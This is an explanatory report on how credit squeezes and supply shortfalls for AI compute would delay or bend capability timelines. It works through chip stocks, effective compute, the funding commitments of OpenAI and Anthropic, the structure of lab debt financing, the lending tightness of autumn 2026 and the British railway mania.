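# How financing and supply shocks to compute would change AI capability timelines

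## What counts as a compute shock, and what does it mean for a timeline to bend?

AI developers build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude by running vast numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. They also need these chips to answer each question a customer asks the finished system. This work is called compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication, and rate a chip by how many it performs each second.

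The leading AI labs increase their use of compute several-fold a year. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Growth at that pace takes borrowed money, electricity, and factories that very few companies know how to run. A compute shock is an event that leaves labs with less compute than the trend would have given them, such as lenders pulling back or a memory maker failing to expand. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study of how far current trends can continue, lists investor sentiment and bottlenecks in chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend.

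A capability timeline is a set of dates by which forecasters expect AI systems to reach particular milestones. A shock shifts the timeline if it delays every later milestone by the same few months, and bends it if it changes the pace of progress so that distant milestones slip further than near ones.

### What a lab does with its compute

Labs use compute in four main ways. Researchers run experiments, in which they train small or partial models to test whether an idea works. A final training run then produces the model the lab releases. Labs also run finished models as AI research agents, which write code and run experiments for the lab's staff. Finally, labs use compute to serve customers.

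Research compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models, which covers the first three uses. Experiment compute is the part of research compute that goes to testing ideas. Inference compute is what a lab uses to run finished models. Most inference compute serves customers, but some runs research agents, and that part also counts as research compute because it helps develop models.

An invented lab might divide 100 units like this:

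| Use | Units | Research compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50 | No |
| Experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models | 33 | Yes |
| AI research agents | 10 | Yes |
| Final training runs | 7 | Yes |

The even split between customers and research resembles OpenAI's in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic put a larger share into research that year, spending about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference.

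In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their research costs. Final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs' share of the operations performed is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

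The line for research agents is the least certain. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August 2026 it counted 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation. Total agent runtime had been below human labour until June. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that a leading company would use 5–10% of its compute in 2027 to run research agents and 35% for the experiments those agents would carry out.

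Labs can also move compute between uses quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. A lab that loses compute could likewise reallocate what remains to protect the use it values most.

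### Chips in place and chips on order

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by its performance relative to Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

That figure is a stock, meaning the number of chips in place at one moment. The operations those chips perform over a year are a flow. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, though real training achieves perhaps a quarter of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in a year. New purchases are also a flow, which adds to the stock. Labs do their research with the whole stock, so a fall in purchases affects them after a delay and by a smaller percentage.

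Suppose the industry starts a year with 100 units of chips and buys 150 more. Its stock grows 2.5-fold to 250, close to the 2.6-fold growth in capacity that Epoch AI measured over a recent year. Then credit becomes scarce, and the next year's purchases fall by half, to 75. Chip makers would call that a crash, but the stock still grows to 325. Its annual growth rate falls from 150% to 30%.

Chip retirements would change this little at first. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it. If chips served for four years and purchases had been growing 2.5-fold annually, the chips retired in any year would equal about 1/39 of the latest year's purchases. Purchases would have to fall by more than 97% before the stock shrank. After several years of weak buying,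 retirements would offset much more of each year's purchases, because the many chips bought just before the slowdown would be reaching the end of their service.

Lead time, the gap between deciding to build capacity and using it, adds a further delay. Data centres already under construction when lenders pull back may still open. A recovery in lending would also produce working chips only after the lead time had passed.

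### Software progress and effective compute

Labs also need less training compute each year to reach a given capability, because algorithms and data improve. This yearly fall is software progress. Many writers call it algorithmic progress, but that is probably a misnomer, according to an opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, because much of the gain may come from data.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a lab uses 4 times as much compute as a year ago, and its methods need only a third of the compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times. It can now train a model that would have needed 12 times last year's compute under last year's methods. The threefold efficiency gain is illustrative. That opinion piece gives a personal best guess of around tenfold a year, with a likely range from twofold to fiftyfold.

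Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so AI could keep improving even if chip growth stopped. If compute stayed flat and methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still triple annually.

### Three measures of capability

Effective compute is an input, so forecasters also need a measure of what models can do before they can estimate when AI will reach a milestone. Three such measures are in wide use.

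The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures the difficulty of tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

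The time horizon's main weakness as a measure of trends is that equal multiples of it are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 proved much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates of the horizon's length are also less certain than estimates of its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is slightly more than one doubling, so the date at which models reach any given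 task length is uncertain by about one doubling time, even without a compute shock.

Models have also outgrown METR's older set of tasks, on which it regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models lag on those that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

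The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, merges scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. It grew out of the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and it borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, a model of capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D has an expected score of

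1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI fits all these numbers at once, then stretches the scale so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index began, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The fit uses benchmark scores alone, with no assumption about compute or release dates, which makes the ECI a fair way to check whether capability follows compute. Its weakness is that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI accepts that it will then overestimate them.

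Measuring pretraining loss requires no test questions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a lab trains a model to predict a huge body of text, which produces a base model. The loss is how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Labs also quote perplexity, the same quantity on another scale. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers, and Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed it as a good candidate in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

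Loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Models with similar loss can therefore differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

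### Slowdown, freeze and cut

Shocks to compute differ in severity. In a growth slowdown, compute grows more slowly than before. In a freeze, it stays level. A compute cut removes part of the compute already in use, as when a lab can no longer pay for the chips it rents.

Plotting effective compute on a logarithmic scale shows how each shock changes a milestone's date. On this scale, multiplying by a given factor always adds the same height, so growth of 12 times a year is a straight line. A milestone is a horizontal line, and its date is where the two lines cross. The table assumes that one milestone is three years away on this trend and another is six. It keeps software progress at threefold a year and changes only compute, which had been growing fourfold.

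| What happens to compute | First milestone arrives after | Second milestone arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Doubles for one year, then fourfold growth again | 3.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Half is lost overnight, then fourfold growth again | 3.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Frozen for one year, then fourfold growth again | 3.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Doubles each year from now on | 4.2 years | 8.3 years |
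| Frozen for good | 6.8 years | 13.6 years |

Each temporary shock delays both milestones by the same amount, because once growth resumes, the new line runs parallel to the old one. The delay depends only on the share of compute missing at that point. A year of doubling instead of quadrupling leaves the lab with half the compute it would have had, and so does losing half its chips overnight, so those two rows agree. If the lab later buys the chips it had put off, it can return to the old line, and milestones beyond that point keep their original dates.

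A timeline bends when a lasting shock changes the growth rate of effective compute. If growth falls from twelvefold to sixfold a year, every milestone takes about 1.39 times (log 12 / log 6) as long to reach. That delays a nearby milestone only slightly but a distant one by years.

The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that software progress stays constant. Labs find better methods by running experiments, which take up most of their research compute, so a long freeze would probably slow software progress too. If that progress fell from threefold to twofold a year, the permanent freeze would put the first milestone almost 11 years away instead of 6.8.

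Real trends are less tidy than the straight line above, and recent bends have been toward faster progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves and got the best fit from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times faster, so the trend both shifted and bent. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026).

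The ECI shows no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers have suggested, as a possible explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Whatever the cause, a bend can appear on one measure and not on another. A compute shock might therefore hold back progress while a line was steepening for other reasons, and no chart would show the progress that was lost.

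### From lenders to models

Several steps separate a financing or supply shock from a weaker model. Money and supply determine how many chips the industry installs. The leading labs get a share of those chips. OpenAI, for example, used roughly 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Each lab then divides its share between research and customers, and research compute, together with software progress, produces capability. Even the link between research compute and capability is loose. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI observed that training compute grew more slowly while the infrastructure build-out continued.

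A shock can shrink or grow at any of these steps. In the earlier example, chip purchases halve and the world's stock grows by 30% instead of 150%. If a leading lab outbids its rivals and raises its share of the stock from 12% to 18%, its compute still nearly doubles. If it also raises its research share from 50% to 60%, its research compute grows about 2.3-fold, close to the 2.5-fold growth it would have had with no shock and unchanged shares. If investors instead lose faith in that lab and its share of the stock drops from 12% to 8%, its compute falls by 13% even though the world's stock has grown.

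## What do AI companies plan to spend, and could a credit squeeze stop them?

AI labs rent most of the compute they use, mainly from large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies buy the chips, build the data centres and recover the cost from tenants over several years. Money can therefore run short either at a lab that cannot pay its rent or at an owner that cannot raise enough money to buy the chips.

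The owners' plans are larger. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reported after the autumn's company results that a handful of hyperscalers expect to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Their profits no longer cover all of this spending. Microsoft borrowed $25 billion, Oracle said it would sell $20 billion of shares and bonds, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by issuing shares. SpaceX, which rents its Colossus computing clusters to AI companies, borrowed $40 billion.

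### OpenAI's projections

OpenAI expects its revenue to grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and it plans to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure over those five years. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) takes these figures from the Financial Times' reporting on a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. OpenAI also expects negative free cash flow of $278 billion over the period, meaning that its running costs and investment would exceed the cash it brings in by that amount, which investors and lenders would have to supply.

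If OpenAI's annual revenue grew steadily from $36 billion to $350 billion, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the compute bill alone. OpenAI's compute plans therefore depend on continued access to capital even if revenue grows that fast. If revenue were a fifth lower each year and spending stayed the same, the company would need roughly $150 billion more in outside funding.

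OpenAI has revised these projections often. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect around $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, nearer $120 billion a year. The July figure works out at $171 billion a year, close to the November 2025 rate. Some of the change may come from differing definitions, since the February target covered compute and the July one covered computing power and infrastructure.

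OpenAI's projected cash burn fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even as its planned spending rose. This can happen because partners finance much of the construction, and their spending does not appear in OpenAI's cash flow. A lab's cash burn is therefore a poor guide to how much borrowing its compute requires.

### Anthropic's listing documents

Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, US law required it to publish its accounts in a registration document, the S-1. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

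Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of the year, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Research therefore took about 80% of the total. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts all compute and infrastructure at 55% of first-half revenue, down from about twice revenue a year earlier. Kahn's two figures add up to 74% of revenue, so the two sources probably define compute spending differently. On either measure, revenue had been growing faster than compute spending.

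That changed in the third quarter, when Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million. The main cause was about $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic said that such compute costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations also contributed. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, the business still made money.

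Long contracts are cheaper, and Anthropic has signed many of them. Its amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

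| Figure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: compute to 2030 | $600bn (February) | $856bn (July) | +43% |
| OpenAI: cash burn, 2026–2030 | $305bn (May) | $278bn (July) | −9% |
| Anthropic: compute commitments | $518bn (September) | $900.9bn (November) | +74% |

The September figure for Anthropic comes from a draft prospectus covered in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Press totals from the first public filing in October ranged from $567 billion to $750 billion, depending on which leases and purchases the reporter counted, so part of the 74% increase again comes from differences in what was counted.

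About $213.8 billion of these obligations relates to arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). But it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity. According to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), Anthropic pays this money only as the clouds deliver the capacity, so a delay in building a data centre also delays payment.

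At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion of revenue in a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of obligations due over the following twelve months, which exclude salaries and other costs. The company could meet these obligations from the $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September. After that first year, the payments scheduled up to 2030 average about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times the current revenue rate. Revenue would reach that level in less than five months if it kept growing at the third quarter's pace. If it stopped growing, the company would have to cover the shortfall from its cash, investments and credit.

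Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

Even if lenders and suppliers deliver everything, the contracts imply slower growth than the industry is used to. 22V Research (2026) estimated from Anthropic's deals that its capacity, measured by the electricity its chips and their buildings can draw, would rise from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. A fifteenfold rise over four or five years is 1.7-fold to 2-fold growth a year. Newer chips do more work per watt, so compute would grow faster than that, but probably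 not fast enough to match the recent fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's compute spending.

### How a lab gets chips it cannot pay for

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue (the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year) was then less than $9 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders put up nearly all of the money, in one set of loans for the chips and another for the buildings.

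The chips are TPUs, Google's own AI processors, which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. The financing works in five steps.

1. Anthropic signs a five-year lease on more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems.
2. A company that exists only for this deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows on the strength of the lease. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several global banks, committed $34.5 billion.
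3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. XPV uses it to buy the racks, which it leases to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom makes up what is still missing on most of the debt, to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

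This last promise is a backstop, and Broadcom does not supply the $34.5 billion. Broadcom earns money when customers deploy more TPUs. Lenders know its finances far better than Anthropic's, so its promise makes them willing to lend more cheaply. XPV divided the debt into three tranches, or layers, with different risks.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment |
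|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Tranche B investors relied only on Anthropic's credit and the resale value of the racks, and asked for 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 investors, who also had Broadcom's backstop. The backstop is worth at most that difference to A2 investors, because part of the difference reflects their being repaid first. So in early 2026 some lenders would lend to Anthropic without a backstop at a higher interest rate, but they supplied only 13% of the money.

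The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Each will lease its data centre to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will supply the space to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

| Site | Capacity (megawatts) | Debt ($bn) | Debt per gigawatt ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
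| Lake Mariner | 378 | 3.20 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | 207 | 1.73 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | 168 | 1.30 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | 245 | 3.25 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | 430 | 5.70 | 13.3 |
| All five | 1,428 | 15.18 | 10.6 |

The developer TeraWulf has promised to fund the completion of the buildings at Lake Mariner, in New York state. Fluidstack starts paying rent under a ten-year lease as each building opens. If Fluidstack misses rent, Google can either pay it and take over the lease or pay a termination sum that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The lenders still charge 7.75%. Epoch AI suggests that this rate reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support, which starts only when the lease starts.

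The chips cost far more than the buildings. Lenders advanced up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt for TPUs and about $10.6 billion for the data centres, or roughly $45 billion together. Around three quarters of the borrowing therefore pays for equipment that wears out or becomes outdated within a few years. The total fits an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in partner content published by The Information, that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion.

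Broadcom has since gone further in supporting Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds at 9% instead of being payable in cash. If Anthropic drew the full sum at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Deferring interest saves a growing company cash in the early years but leaves it with a much larger debt if the growth does not come.

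### Dearer loans and no loans

Lenders can respond to bad news by charging more or by refusing to lend. For a lab's supply of chips the difference is large. Consider $30 billion of chips that a borrower pays off in equal instalments over five years. The yearly payment is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the sum borrowed, r the interest rate and n the number of years. At 5.75%, the rate on tranche A2, this comes to $7.1 billion a year. At 8.5%, the rate on tranche B, it comes to $7.6 billion. Removing the backstop and the priority in repayment adds less than 8% to the bill.

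Most of each loan payment repays principal, because the chips must earn back their cost before they become obsolete. Interest matters much more for long-lived assets.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment on $30bn over 5 years | Yearly payment on $30bn over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | $7.1bn | $2.6bn |
| 8.5% | $7.6bn | $3.2bn |
| 15% | $8.9bn | $4.8bn |

If interest rates rose to 15%, chips paid off over five years would cost about a quarter more, and a power plant or building paid off over 20 years would cost nearly twice as much. Expensive credit would therefore discourage spending on power and construction sooner than spending on chips.

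The industry in the earlier example has 100 units of chips and plans to buy 150 more within the year, this time entirely on five-year loans at 5.75%. With methods improving threefold, its effective compute would grow 7.5-fold. If lenders raise the rate to 8.5% and the buyers keep their yearly payments as planned, they can afford 7% fewer new chips, and the stock reaches 239 units instead of 250. This delays milestones by about eight days. At a rate of 15%, the delay is about three and a half weeks.

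If lenders refused to lend at all, buyers would have to pay for chips outright. The $7.1 billion that would have covered the first instalment on $30 billion of chips would buy only $7.1 billion of chips. Purchases would fall by about three quarters, the stock would reach only 135 units, and milestones would slip by three to four months after one year.

Even if lenders never return, the delay levels off at just under six months, assuming the buyers' planned payments keep rising 2.5-fold a year. It levels off because each year the buyers also avoid the instalments on chips they did not buy on credit, and spend that money on new ones. In this arithmetic, borrowing lets companies buy chips earlier, so losing it delays their purchases without lowering the long-run growth rate.

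The weakest assumption is that payments keep growing 2.5-fold a year. That requires ever more cash from customers or shareholders, and an event that frightened every lender would probably frighten customers and shareholders too. The example also leaves out old debts, chip retirement, and any effect of scarce compute on the search for better methods. It suggests that a credit squeeze would do lasting damage mainly by slowing growth in revenue and investment, rather than through interest rates.

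### The tightening of autumn 2026

Hoffman (2026) wrote in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* that fear among the lenders behind the AI boom was "sharpening noticeably" by mid-October. Later that month, the head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was approaching the limit of what it could lend to the sector. Once it reached that limit, the bank would have to turn down even loans it judged sound, because it would already have too much money in one industry.

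On 30 October the credit rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, citing negative cash flow and uncertainty about its capital spending. By then, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI, and Huang had said that demand from newer cloud companies was enormous but capital was scarce.

OpenAI had the most public difficulty raising money. It first sought $30 billion, secured about $11 billion, and then cut its target to $20 billion. It also accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion after seeking $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). The lower valuation made little difference to existing owners, since selling $20 billion of new shares gives away about 1.6% of the company instead of 1.4%. The shortage of buyers was the greater problem. OpenAI extended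 the round, which was still open on 2 December (Pritchard, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, 2026). It also postponed its stock-market listing until 2027 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic met no such resistance. It raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest IPO on record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). With the money it already had at the end of September, Anthropic had about three times what it needed to meet its obligations over the following twelve months.

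Investors became choosier in the autumn but kept investing. Bank of America analysts agreed, and said capital was still ample for companies with strong credit ratings and for projects with a supplier's backing. Borrowers with neither, such as smaller cloud companies and developers without a large tenant, are most at risk. Their problems can still affect a leading lab, because Anthropic's new data centres depend on companies such as TeraWulf and Fluidstack.

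### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate constraint on frontier compute. Its main evidence is that lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a company with less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, much of the money before its revenue grew sharply. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May, so it could support far larger loans. Each deal also gives lenders a contract they can copy and a payment record they can study. A preliminary deal for a further $36 billion of chip leases follows the same design and would take the total to about $71 billion, according to the trade outlet Forkast.

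The events of the autumn weaken this argument without refuting it. Epoch AI studied only one borrower, which turned out to be the one investors liked best. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February, nearly three times what Anthropic's was when Anthropic announced its programme, yet by autumn OpenAI could not fill a $30 billion round. The two cases are not strictly comparable, because selling shares is different from borrowing against a guaranteed lease, but revenue evidently does not determine how much money outsiders will supply.

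Financing in 2027 and 2028 depends more on whether one chip company can credibly guarantee many more deals than on whether lenders liked the first one. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone present the first chip deal as the start of a platform that will support more than 20 gigawatts of deployments through 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Broadcom's exposure on the first gigawatt or so is up to $29 billion. If it backed all 20 gigawatts on the same terms, its guarantees could reach $580 billion. The actual total would be lower, since each guarantee shrinks as the lab makes its payments, and lenders may ask for less support as they gain experience.

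AI revenue may also fall short. The research firm Gartner estimated that data centres must earn $8.5 trillion in total by 2030 to repay their owners' investment, as Ma reported, and expected AI to bring in at most $3.6 trillion. If that forecast is close to right, lenders will eventually want to stop lending. Labs' revenue has beaten forecasts before, Anthropic's most of all, and this is probably the main reason lenders have kept lending.

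A credit squeeze looks unlikely to stop the compute growth already under contract for 2027, but it could well slow growth that labs have yet to finance, especially for any lab that investors come to see as second-best.

### How a squeeze could feed itself

A guarantee protects a lender less when the same event would hurt both the borrower and the guarantor, as it would here. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would face claims from the chip lenders just as it lost a major customer. Fluidstack would lose its tenant, and Google could face claims at five data centres. Lenders would try to sell the TPU racks after a very large buyer had left the market, so the racks would fetch less and Broadcom would owe more. Google would also lose on its own contracts with Anthropic, which total at least $121.3 billion.

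Because the Broadcom platform is meant to serve several labs, a default by one could also hurt the others. It would use up some of the guarantor's credit and make new loans to the other labs more expensive or impossible, even if their own sales were healthy. Other parts of the industry depend on similar promises. Nebius, a newer cloud company, borrows on the strength of Meta's commitment to buy any chips that Nebius cannot rent to others, according to a Nebius executive in partner content published by The Information. A fall in Meta's credit rating would make that commitment less valuable to Nebius's lenders.

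Falling share prices could also limit spending. When the hyperscalers confirmed their spending plans in the autumn, their shares fell. A company that plans to sell shares, as Meta does, must then sell more of them to raise the same sum, and its owners may start to object to the spending. Companies don't necessarily wait for calm markets to raise money. A committee of Meta's board argued that the company should raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". If every borrower reasons this way, they all try to raise money at once and cause the shortage they fear.

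The slowest loop runs through the models, and it affects timelines most directly. A lab borrows against future sales, which depend on having good models and enough capacity to serve them. Anthropic, for example, earned about 80% of its first-half revenue from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, while its obligations reached $900.9 billion by November. Competition is already pushing prices down, and cheaper models and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

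Some of the capital depends directly on sales. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. A lab that missed its targets would lose investor funding just as its revenue fell short. It could also lose some of its compute quickly. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to the Colossus clusters, under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic could use that clause to cut spending in a bad year, but SpaceX could also use it to take the chips away in a good one.

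A lab under this pressure has reason to cut research before it cuts service to customers. On Kahn's figures, Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute it spent serving customers in the first half of 2026. For each of those dollars, it spent another four on research compute, which earned nothing that year except through models already on sale. Cutting experiments and training would save the most cash with the least immediate loss of revenue. Customers would notice only when the next model came out weaker or later than a rival's, and by then lenders would be seeing lower sales.

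## What happened to progress when earlier investment booms ended?

Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, describe some 200 booms that needed physical construction, drawn from a study of nearly 800 technologies. Three in four ended in a bust, and share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. These figures measure investors' losses, but the dates of AI milestones depend more on how far construction falls, how much equipment stays in use, and whether the technology keeps improving.

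### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1845. The lines of the 1830s were paying good dividends, and investors rushed to fund more. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, estimates that real investment came to about £180 million from the end of 1843 to the end of 1853, or 3–4% a year of Britain's annual GDP of £460–600 million. Railway investment peaked at 7% of GDP, half of all investment in the economy, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*.

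Railway shares peaked in mid-1845 and then fell for about four years. Investment kept rising until 1847, and even in early 1850, when shares were at their lowest, it was far higher than in 1845. One reason is that investors paid for shares in instalments, with a small deposit up front and the rest due whenever the company called for it, so money promised in 1845 could arrive years later. Anthropic's chip lenders have made a similar promise to release money in stages.

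A fall in share prices does not always end a boom. Shares collapsed early in the railway mania of the 1830s, but companies kept building for years and eventually made high profits.

Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new railway line in the 1840s. Companies had built only about half of it by the early 1850s, but that was enough to triple the network. Investors had hoped for dividends of 10% but received about 2.8% a year from 1849 to 1858, slightly less than government debt had paid when they bought their shares. The *Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were "an honour to our age and country: commercially, they are great failures". Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that investors had trustworthy figures at the time showing that demand would fall short.

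*Internet economics, Internet evolution, and misleading networking myths* (Odlyzko, 2005) reports that railway traffic and revenue each grew tenfold between 1850 and 1900 while mileage grew threefold, so each mile of track carried over three times as much. Investors also returned, putting roughly another £180 million into railways during the 1860s.

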